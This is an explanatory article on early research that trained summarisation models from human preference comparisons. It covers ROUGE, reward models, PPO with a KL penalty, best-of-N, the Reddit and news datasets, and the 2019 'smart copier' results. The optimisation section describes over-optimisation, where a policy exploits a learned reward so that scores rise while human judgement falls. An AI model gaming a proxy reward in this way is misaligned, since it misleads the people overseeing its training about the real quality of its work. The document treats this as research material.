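# Text summarisation as a testbed for learning from human preferences

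## Summaries, scores and training on human comparisons

Text summarisation is the task of writing a shorter text that keeps the essential content of a longer one. It has a long history in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Around 2019, researchers at OpenAI began developing a method for training language models on what people prefer instead of on a formula, and they worked mainly with summaries. Language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to summaries and to two simpler tasks of style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dealt only with summaries.

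Learning from human preferences means training a model on people's choices between its outputs. In the most common version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the choices first train a second model to score outputs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores. Researchers disagree about how relevant success at summarising is to a model's general helpfulness, and much of the disagreement depends on whether they treat summarisation as a testbed or as a proxy.

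### Kinds of summary and two datasets

An extractive summary copies sentences from its source. It rarely states anything false, but it can include material the reader does not need. An abstractive summary puts the content in new words. It can compress a text much more, but it can also introduce claims the source does not support, which is a failure of faithfulness.

A reference summary is the human-written summary that comes with a document in a dataset. Models learn by imitating references, and automatic scores are computed by comparing summaries with them, so a flaw in the references affects both training and scoring. Lead-3 is a baseline that uses the first three sentences of the document as its summary. It is hard to beat on news because news writers tend to put the main facts first.

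The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset pairs Reddit posts with short summaries written by the people who posted them. Stiennon and colleagues filtered its roughly three million posts down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The CNN/DM dataset pairs news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights that the sites published beside them. Stiennon and colleagues trained on TL;DR and kept CNN/DM for testing, mainly because simply copying text from the article already does very well on news.

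### ROUGE

Human judgement of summaries is slow and costs money, so the field has long relied on an automatic score called ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced it, describes a family of measures that count the units a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. The commonest member is ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the word sequences to count. In the form that *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) sets out, it is a fraction:

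ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences of the reference that the candidate also contains) / (all N-word sequences of the reference)

A summary can get a perfect ROUGE-1 score even if it reverses who did what. If the reference is "the mother sued her son" and the candidate is "the son sued her mother", all five words of the reference occur in the candidate, so ROUGE-1 is 5/5, or 1.0. The reference has four two-word sequences ("the mother", "mother sued", "sued her" and "her son"), and only "sued her" occurs in the candidate, so ROUGE-2 is 1/4.

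ROUGE can just as easily give a low score to an accurate summary. "A woman took her child to court" is a fair paraphrase of the reference, but the only word they share is "her". Its ROUGE-1 is 1/5 and its ROUGE-2 is zero, so it ranks below the sentence that reverses the facts on both measures.

ROUGE-L, another ROUGE measure, is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. In the mother and son example, that sequence is "the … sued her", three words out of five, which gives 0.6. Lin (2004) used a similar case to motivate ROUGE-L in the slides that presented the measures. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because the only word pair each shares with the reference is "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives them different scores, 3/4 and 2/4.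 But it still counts matching words, and the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how badly the second candidate misleads.

All of these fractions measure recall, the share of the reference that the candidate recovers. A candidate can raise its recall just by being longer, so researchers often also compute precision, the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. *Abstractive Summarization of Large Document Collections Using GPT* (2023) illustrates both with the reference "John really loves data science" and a candidate that drops "really". Recall is 4/5 and precision is 4/4. Papers usually report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 0.89. How closely any of these scores matches readers' judgement has to be measured.

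### From comparisons to a reward model

The simplest way to train a summariser is imitation. A model already trained to predict general text is then trained to make the reference summaries more probable, and the result is the supervised baseline. Stiennon and colleagues object that this method does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing one synonym over another. It also rewards the model for reproducing bad references as well as good ones. Several groups had instead used reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues aimed their method at tasks where programmed rewards poorly represent the real goal, and based the reward on people's choices.

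For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the policy (the language model in training), its initial version, various baselines and the human references. A labeller, a person paid to choose between outputs, then picked the better of two summaries of the same post. Ziegler and colleagues showed four candidates at a time, so that labellers could compare more options for each source they read. They asked for a choice rather than a score because, in early trials, people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores.

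The comparisons then train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised baseline, which already handles language, and added a layer that outputs a single number r for a post and a summary. A formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to choices. If two summaries of one post have rewards r1 and r2, the probability that a person prefers the first is

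σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If one summary's reward is 1 point higher than another's, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

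and the total is the average over all comparisons. A few values show how it behaves.

| Gap between the two rewards | Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary | Loss if they do | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is high when the model scores the rejected summary far above the preferred one, but it barely falls when a gap that already favours the preferred summary widens. When labellers disagree about similar pairs, the loss is lowest at a moderate gap that matches the split among them. For example, if 73% of labellers favour one summary over another, the best-fitting gap is 1.

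The minus sign in the loss matters because a model that minimised log σ without it would learn to score the worse summary higher. Ziegler and colleagues print their loss without the sign, and so do Stiennon and colleagues in the NeurIPS version of their 2020 paper. The omission is evidently a typesetting slip, and the revised text of the 2020 paper restores the sign.

With four candidates, Ziegler and colleagues divide e^r for the chosen summary by the sum of e^r over all four, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that fraction. A summary that scores 1 above each of its three rivals has a 48% chance of being chosen, compared with 25% if the choice were random. With two candidates, the fraction reduces to σ(r1 − r2).

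The predicted preference between two summaries depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so the raw scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries average 0, and Ziegler and colleagues normalise theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the original language model. A reward is therefore meaningful only as a prediction of how these labellers would compare one summary with another.

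### Optimising the policy

The policy now writes summaries of new posts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. This step needs no reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as they had with usable references. The policy receives one reward at the end of each summary, although it chose every token separately.

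Both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples a batch of outputs and compares the reward of each with the reward predicted by a second network, the value function. It then makes the tokens of outputs that scored above the prediction more probable, and the tokens of those that scored below it less probable. It also limits how much a single batch can change these probabilities, so that a few samples with unusually high or low rewards cannot distort the policy.

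Left to itself, the optimiser would look for anything the reward model scores highly, including text unlike any that labellers ever saw. The reward model has no evidence there, and its scores may be worthless. Over-optimisation is the name for pushing a policy so far towards a learned score that the score keeps rising while human judgement of the output falls. To hold the policy back, both papers subtract a penalty from the reward:

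R = r − β log(π / π_start)

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to the summary it wrote, π_start is the probability that the starting model gives to the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model is the supervised baseline for Stiennon and colleagues and the pretrained language model for Ziegler and colleagues.

For a single summary, the logarithm may be positive or negative. Its average over the summaries that the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter policy at β = 0.05, and it ended 14 nats from its start, so the average deduction was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. On the Bradley–Terry scale, two summaries are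 0.7 apart when people would choose the better one 67% of the time. Moving away from the starting point improves the average reward after the deduction only if it raises the average reward before the deduction by more than 0.7.

A summary with a log ratio of 14 nats is about 1.2 million times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so an average factor of only about 1.3 per token is enough to produce it in a 48-token summary.

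Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to another. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^20, or roughly 485 million. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore still permit enormous changes, and where a real policy ends up depends on how long it trains as well as on β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could finish at quite different distances from the starting policy. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target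 and lowering it when the KL was below.

Both papers note that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs. Concentrating probability on a few summaries pushes π far above π_start for those summaries, which increases the penalty.

The trained policy writes summaries that differ from the ones labellers compared, so the loop repeats to train the reward model on judgements of the new summaries. Ziegler and colleagues tested online collection, in which labelling continues while the policy trains. They retrained the reward model from scratch on the accumulated labels 19 times during a run, and scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of training. They also tested offline collection, in which labellers judged only samples from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues used an intermediate approach, sending large batches to labellers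 and retraining on everything gathered so far, though they say that they revised the procedure during the project and did not follow a strict cycle.

### Best-of-N

A reward model can improve output without any reinforcement learning. Best-of-N draws N outputs from an unchanged model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This shifts computation from training to use, since the model must generate N drafts for every summary a reader sees.

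Choosing the best draft still shifts the distribution of what comes out, and one can calculate by how much. Line up all possible outputs from lowest reward to highest and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N draws lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its density at u is therefore N·u^(N−1), against 1 for a single draw, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

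KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats. Reaching a distance of 14 nats from the starting model this way would take more than three million drafts per summary, so best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation at any practical N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the KL, although Stiennon and colleagues give it as an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Even if the best sample is always the better output, the true KL is only log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The error comes from repeated draws of the same output, so it is small when every output is improbable. If no summary has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the KL by less than 0.01 nats at N = 64. The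 formula is probably close for free-form summaries of a few dozen tokens.

The same paper gives an upper bound on the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's output is preferred to another's. With the reward model as judge, the best of N drafts beats one fresh draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 98.5% at N = 64, because the fresh draft has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring highest among N + 1 drafts from the same model. Human readers may disagree with the reward model, and the win rate based on their judgments can be far lower.

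### Testbed and proxy

A testbed is a task used to develop a method. Summarisation succeeds as a testbed if it leads to a training procedure that produces summaries people judge to be better, and if the faults researchers find and fix in developing it would also occur on other tasks. They can then apply the procedure to those tasks by collecting new comparisons. The summarising model itself need not be good at anything else.

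Summarisation is a good proxy for general helpfulness if results on summaries predict how well an assistant does what its users want across the whole range of their requests. To show this, someone has to rank several models or training methods by win rate on summaries, rank them again by win rate on general requests, and find that the two orders largely agree. Several systems are necessary because two would fall in the same order half the time by luck, while five would do so only once in 120. The systems should also be of similar size, since larger models tend to do better at most things and a small model would rank below a large one on almost any language task.

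If method A beats method B on summaries because it works well for outputs of 48 tokens, but B wins in long conversations, then summarisation has failed as a proxy for choosing between them. It could still be an excellent testbed if researchers learned from it how to instruct labellers, fit a reward model and set the size of the KL penalty.

The literature also uses the word "proxy" for scores. Stiennon and colleagues call ROUGE and imitating reference summaries rough proxies for summary quality, and a reward model is a proxy in the same sense. A score may measure summary quality poorly even if human judgements of those summaries predict helpfulness on other tasks. A reward model could also match readers' taste in summaries perfectly without showing how the same system would handle a request for legal advice or code.

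## Why researchers chose summarisation

The two OpenAI papers each explain in a few sentences why summarisation is a good testbed. Neither claims that the quality of a model's summaries predicts how helpful it will be at other tasks. Some practical advantages that probably mattered as much as the stated reasons appear only in the descriptions of the method.

### The stated reasons

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to train language models on objectives closer to the behaviour people care about, and they chose abstractive summarisation in English "to make short-term progress" towards that goal. The task had a long research history. They also considered it subjective and thought the quality of a summary was difficult to measure without human judgement, citing several critics who had found that ROUGE correlates poorly with people's assessments.

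The more important reason is that no formula captures the quality of a summary. If one did, reinforcement learning could maximise it and nobody would need to pay labellers. But people must also be able to recognise a good summary, or their choices would be noise. In its post on the 2020 paper, OpenAI calls deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward", in contrast to tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave.

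That description seems optimistic, given that Ziegler and colleagues had listed ambiguity among their main difficulties the year before. A labeller can often tell whether a single summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but choosing among four summaries that each fail in a different way is harder, and two honest labellers may weigh the failings differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or correct them, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real. The 2020 team kept the comparisons and focused on training the labellers.

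Stiennon and colleagues also remark that when a summariser makes up facts, its mistakes are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", since a reader can check the original article. They say this while arguing that the research matters because more capable systems will do more important work and make subtler, more harmful mistakes. They do not give it as a reason for choosing the task, but it is still fair to count it in favour of summaries, because a method under development will often go wrong. In one of the 2019 style experiments, a change to the code reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent English that labellers would like as little as possible. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. Training ran overnight, and the researchers noticed the problem only when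 it had finished.

The 2019 paper's reasons concern language in general. Besides the weakness of programmed rewards, AI safety was a motive. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Two proposals in particular, debate and amplification, need people and models to exchange complex ideas in words. In debate, models argue with each other in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person uses the help of models to answer questions too hard to answer alone, and the results are used to train a stronger model. The post adds that learning rewards for language lets criteria such as "don't lie" play a part in training.

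These arguments support using dialogue at least as well as they support using summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues call interactive tasks such as dialogue "particularly relevant", because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it, and because a model trained by imitation is more likely to drift away from its training data in a long conversation. They also say they had in mind tasks where supervised data is missing or insufficient. Summarisation is an odd example, since both of their datasets include a reference summary for every document.

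### The other candidates

The general method came from work on games and simulated robots, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues published in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The 2019 team followed that paper in asking people to pick the best of several outputs. Games and simulated robots are simple environments, and OpenAI wrote in its 2019 post that they do not capture the complexity of language.

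Ziegler and colleagues tested continuing stories in a given style as well as summarisation. The model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and wrote 24 more. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one version of the task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

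The style tasks were too easy to reveal much about the method. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about as well as those trained on 5,000, and collecting the choices online rather than offline made no clear difference, though it did for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a pretrained model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The labellers also judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A summary has to be accurate and complete as well as readable, so the reward model has more to learn.

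Kreutzer and colleagues had already tried to improve an online shop's translations using 148,000 five-star ratings of about 70,000 product titles from real users. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports that the results were disappointing and that the earlier team suspected the ratings were unreliable. It therefore examines how to collect consistent feedback from people and how well a model can learn to estimate it. Most earlier successes in this line of work had used simulated feedback. Neither OpenAI paper explains why the researchers did not choose translation, but a likely drawback is that a person needs two languages to judge whether a translation is faithful, and only one to judge a summary.

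*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used a fixed collection of conversations between people and chat models. The researchers extracted several reward functions from these conversations, so nobody had to choose between replies. They trained on the rewards without collecting new data, then put the resulting systems online to talk to people. This avoids the cost of labelling, but the researchers have to decide which signs in a conversation show that the person liked it. With summaries, they can ask people which of two is better. Both OpenAI papers credit Jaques and colleagues as a source of their KL penalty.

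### APRIL, an earlier summariser trained on preferences

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) had already applied preference learning to summarisation in *APRIL*. Their system summarises a group of documents on one topic by extracting sentences, up to a length of about 100 tokens, and learns what a user wants from their choices between pairs of drafts. They used preferences mainly because reference summaries take so much work to produce. They cite an estimate that a simple evaluation at the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of shared tests for summarisers, required 3,000 hours of human work, and argue that people find it easier to state a preference than to write a summary.

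The existing method for learning from such preferences, Structured Prediction from Partial Information (SPPI), used each answer for one update and then discarded it. It also tended to ask about pairs of summaries that it estimated to be far apart in quality. These questions help to separate good summaries from bad ones, but finding the best summary this way takes many of them. On other language tasks, SPPI had needed hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a simulated user who never made mistakes.

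APRIL has two phases. In the first, the program shows the user the summaries whose quality is most uncertain under its current ranking, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the user's answers so far. Ten answers are too few to produce a useful ranking, so the program combines this model with a ready-made heuristic for summary quality. The model gets a weight of 0.3 after ten comparisons and 0.7 after a hundred. In the second phase, reinforcement learning assembles a summary sentence by sentence. The reward comes when the summary is complete and equals the share of all possible summaries that rank below it. Because the ranking can score any number of drafts, ten answers from a user are enough for 5,000 rounds of training.

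Like the OpenAI experiments, APRIL collects comparisons, learns a score from them and then uses reinforcement learning. But APRIL starts a new ranking for every topic, so one user's answers don't help it with the next set of documents. OpenAI's reward models had to score summaries of posts that no labeller had read.

Gao and colleagues tested APRIL mainly on simulated users. They defined such a user's real opinion of a summary as

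U = ROUGE-1 / 0.47 + ROUGE-2 / 0.22 + ROUGE-SU4 / 0.18

where ROUGE-SU4 is a variant that also counts pairs of words with a few other words between them. The divisors are close to the highest scores an extractive summary could reach, so the best possible summary has a U of about 3. A perfect user always picks the draft with the higher U. One kind of imperfect user picks at random in 10% or 30% of cases. Another picks the first draft with probability σ((U1 − U2)/m), which makes mistakes likelier when the drafts are close. If two drafts differ by 0.3, this user finds the better one 73% of the time at m = 0.3 and 57% of the time at m = 1.

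On the 2004 conference data, the system scored 0.372 on ROUGE-1 before any comparisons. With a perfect user, APRIL reached 0.410 after ten comparisons, while SPPI reached 0.392 after a hundred. With the least reliable user the gap was small, with 0.388 for APRIL and 0.381 for SPPI. Results on the other two datasets were similar, and Gao and colleagues conclude that ten rounds with APRIL work at least as well as a hundred with SPPI.

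This is good evidence that APRIL recovers a hidden preference quickly. It cannot show that learning from people gives better summaries than maximising ROUGE, because ROUGE both defined the simulated user's opinion and measured the result. Seven real readers compared the two systems' summaries on three topics and all preferred APRIL's every time, but both systems had learned from the perfect simulated user. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), by the same authors, reports that real users could easily give reliable preferences and that APRIL also beat the earlier method in experiments with them.

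Gao and colleagues justified their simulated users by citing work in which people's preferences correlated highly with ROUGE. The OpenAI researchers started from the view that this correlation is weak.

By 2019, more than one group was working on the idea. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 CNN/DM summaries at about the same time as OpenAI's first experiment. APRIL was the work of three members of Böhm's group.

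### Practical advantages

Summarisation was also convenient in several ways that neither OpenAI team gives as reasons for choosing it. The first is that material was plentiful. The reinforcement learning step needs only posts, so Stiennon and colleagues could have their policy write a million summaries during training while using each of the roughly 273,000 training posts fewer than four times on average. The 2019 runs used two million summaries.

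Summaries are also short. The 2019 policy wrote up to 75 tokens, and the 2020 target was under 48. Short outputs take little compute to generate and little time to judge, and a single reward at the end has to account for fewer token choices. This makes summaries convenient for research, but Stiennon and colleagues expected learning from human feedback to be especially important for long outputs, where models trained by imitation can go badly wrong.

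Labellers also read less per preference when they compare several summaries of the same post at once. Suppose a post has 500 tokens and each summary has 75. Comparing two summaries means reading 650 tokens for one preference. Picking the best of four means reading 800 tokens for three preferences, one over each rejected summary, or about 267 tokens per preference. Ziegler and colleagues mention this benefit as a reason to show four options at once, not as a reason to choose summarisation. It would apply to any task that pairs a long source with short outputs, and the 2020 team gave it up when they returned to comparing pairs.

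Finally, a pretrained language model can attempt the task without any change to its design. OpenAI treated every task in the 2019 project as text completion. For summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of the article or post and let the model continue. The starting model's summaries were often wrong, but enough were plausible for labellers to compare.

### Reddit posts instead of news

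Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts instead of the more commonly used CNN/DM news articles because news left too little room for improvement. When their labellers rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, the lead-3 baseline, which copies an article's first three sentences, averaged 6.23 and the human-written references 5.54. T5, a Google model fine-tuned on those references, scored 5.92 while copying extensively from the articles.

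Length accounts for much of the gap in ratings between lead-3 summaries and the references. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries tend to cover more. Among lead-3 summaries, ratings were 0.34 points higher for each additional 100 characters. Shortening them by 161 characters on average should therefore lower their average rating by about 0.55 points, to 5.68, which is still slightly above the references. A model that imitated the references perfectly would do no better than a program that copies an article's first three sentences, and Stiennon and colleagues note that this calls the need for sophisticated methods into question.

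The researchers were surprised enough to check their labellers' work. Among 143 comparisons, lead-3 scored at least three points higher than the reference summary in 20, while the reference led by a similar margin in only 7. Leaving out those 20 cases would have improved the references' relative score by about half a point. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted one of the article's key points. In 10, it contained information missing from the article, so at least three references had both faults.

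Both faults arise because the news sites often wrote their highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A highlight can skip the main event because the headline has announced it. It can also include facts that are not in the article, and a labeller who has only the article will treat those as inventions. Stiennon and colleagues found the low ratings reasonable and warned against treating the highlights as reference summaries.

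They report that simple extractive baselines did poorly with their labellers on TL;DR. A personal story on Reddit often builds slowly to its point, so the opening sentences make a worse summary. But the difficulty also depends on who is judging. In the 2019 experiment, labellers preferred lead-3 to the Reddit references in 97% of comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Changing the dataset without also changing how the labellers worked would not have been enough to discourage copying.

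### What the Reddit data contain

Völske and colleagues collected the original posts for *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization* (2017). Stiennon and colleagues then removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, and follow-up posts that make sense only to someone who has read an earlier one. They also removed posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex or suicide, and any post longer than 512 tokens. They kept only 29 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities), which they chose because the general population could understand the posts. This left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning.

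In a second round of filtering, the researchers enforced length limits on the summaries and removed some profanity, which left the 123,169 pairs for imitation. They had noticed that summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor. They also wanted the references to overlap in length with the policy's summaries, which tended towards the upper limit, so that they could separate the effects of length and quality. As a later check, they ran the reward model on the discarded summaries, which scored more than 0.5 points lower on average. This lowers the odds of being preferred by a factor of about 1.6.

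Grouping the subreddits in the training set by subject gives the following picture.

| Subject | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships, dating and break-ups (4 subreddits) | 75,702 | 64.9% |
| AskReddit, a forum for general questions | 15,440 | 13.2% |
| tifu, where people confess their blunders | 7,685 | 6.6% |
| Personal finance, legal advice and jobs (3 subreddits) | 5,393 | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including pets, travel and fitness (20 subreddits) | 12,502 | 10.7% |

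A typical post is a first-person account of an everyday problem that ends with a request for advice. In one example from the paper, a 20-year-old man is going to the beach for his first proper date and asks what to bring. Labellers need no special knowledge to judge a summary of such a post. Technical and scholarly writing is almost absent, and even the books and cooking forums together contribute only 275 posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that relationship advice is a fairly specific domain, but they cite their news results as evidence that the models had not become too specialised. Another drawback is that Reddit posts often contain offensive or biased material, which a model trained to summarise them can reproduce.

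### Hindsight

Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the 2020 paper, defends his work on the method between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but he does not argue for summarisation in particular. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that would arise if it worked. He wanted to get a basic version running first, partly to observe how it failed and partly because proposals such as debate rely on the same components. He had hoped to apply it to language models by the first half of 2018, but a 2017 prototype, built on an older kind of network, was not promising enough to scale up.

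This account agrees with the safety motive in the 2019 paper, though it puts more weight on convincing sceptics that the method was feasible. Christiano also describes the 2020 experiment as polishing the earlier result until it seemed ready for production, and says some of the team then began to use it in production. The 2020 paper says little about products.

Christiano's view of imitation departs further from the 2020 paper. The paper reports big gains over models trained only to imitate, whereas Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitation learning worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. Both claims can be true, because the paper's supervised baseline imitated summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A fairer baseline would have imitated good summaries written by paid labellers, who would have spent as many hours writing them as they spent comparing summaries. Stiennon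 and colleagues left that test out because it was too expensive, so some of the advantage they measured may come from the weakness of the Reddit summaries.

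## Human comparisons in the 2019 and 2020 experiments

In both OpenAI experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones. The researchers did not trust the 2019 result because their model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. They then changed how they collected judgements, and in 2020 they reported a similar preference that they trusted.

### The 2019 experiment

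Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main policy learned from 60,000 labels. For each label, one labeller chose the best of four summaries, and labelling continued while the policy trained. The policy started from GPT-2 after general pretraining and was not trained on the reference summaries.

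The researchers trained several other systems for comparison. A supervised baseline learned to imitate the reference summaries, and a combined model started from that baseline and then learned from 60,000 labels. Other versions of the main policy learned from only 15,000 or 30,000 labels, or from 60,000 labels that all concerned samples from the original GPT-2. For each pair of systems, three labellers compared the two summaries of each of 1,024 documents, and the majority decided the winner. The table gives the share of documents on which the main policy won.

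| Opponent of the main policy | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | News (CNN/DM) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| Same method, labels collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The policy's 96% win rate against the references is hard to take at face value, because the simple lead-3 baseline beat the references about as often and also beat the policy head to head. With 1,024 documents, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the policy's 45% win rate against lead-3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

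The effect of extra labels is less clear. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one trained with 30,000, but easily beat the one trained with 15,000. The 40% figure is more than six standard errors below 50%, so the choice of posts can't explain it. More likely, the two training runs turned out differently. Ziegler and colleagues suspect noise, and they mention elsewhere that runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labellers. The same doubt applies to the 64% win rate for online collection, which the paper's introduction gives as 71%.

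### Smart copiers

The main policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Unlike some earlier summarisers, it had no built-in copying mechanism and learned to copy during training. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because the models vary what they copy.

The policy repeated the document's first three words at the start of 28.3% of its Reddit summaries and 77.6% of its news summaries. The rate fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey", and to 1.4% for news articles that opened with a short label and a colon. The original GPT-2 also avoided copying these openings, so the researchers could not show that the reward model had learned anything subtler than to reward copying.

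One news article was about a solar-powered plane grounded in China. The policy summarised it by copying two sentences, one about the weather that had stopped the plane and one about an overnight stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks. The human-written reference mentions that the flight was meant to demonstrate renewable energy, which the copied sentences leave out.

Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each system on each dataset, and counted a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it. The next table shows these counts alongside the share of copied sentences, which is derived from figures in OpenAI's post on the experiment.

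| System | Copied sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

The supervised baseline and the combined model paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed the meaning. These counts are the only judgements of their own that Ziegler and colleagues report. They routinely labelled results during the project but felt uneasy about publishing the numbers.

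The combined model got the same amount of human feedback as the main policy but was hardly more accurate than the supervised baseline. Perhaps GPT-2 was too weak to paraphrase reliably, whatever labellers rewarded. Labellers may also have rewarded copying more than accuracy, and a model that already paraphrased may have been slow to start copying.

### Why labellers chose copies

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence. Because those summaries were accurate, labellers chose them, and training made copying more common.

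This explains why labellers preferred copies to summaries from models that made things up, but not why they also preferred copies to the references. OpenAI's post says the researchers found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so the other explanation is that labellers were taking a shortcut. Labellers can quickly see whether a summary repeats the source, and those in a hurry can follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

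The shortcut explanation fits the Reddit results better than the news results. Like the 2019 labellers, the closely trained labellers of 2020 preferred lead-3 on news, and they had good reasons to, but they rated simple extractive summaries of Reddit posts poorly. So some of the 2019 preference for summaries copied from news articles was probably sound judgement.

Quality control failed to catch the problem. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed test questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The test questions used summaries from the original GPT-2, so they became recognisable once the trained policy began to write differently. Labels also had to come back quickly, typically about 30 minutes after the model wrote the summaries. By the time the company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

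Low agreement between authors and labellers was another warning. Two of the paper's authors each judged 100 sets of four Reddit summaries that several labellers had also judged. The two authors chose the same summary 61% of the time, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, and an author and a labeller agreed 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The paper's text gives 46% as the rate between authors and labellers, but its table lists that figure for pairs of labellers. The same mismatch appears for the sentiment task, so both numbers in the text probably came from the wrong row of the table.

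If the table is right, labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them shared a criterion that the researchers did not. On the sentiment task, however, labellers agreed with the researchers more often (44%) than with each other (38%). The margins of error are several points wide, so these results give the shortcut explanation only some support.

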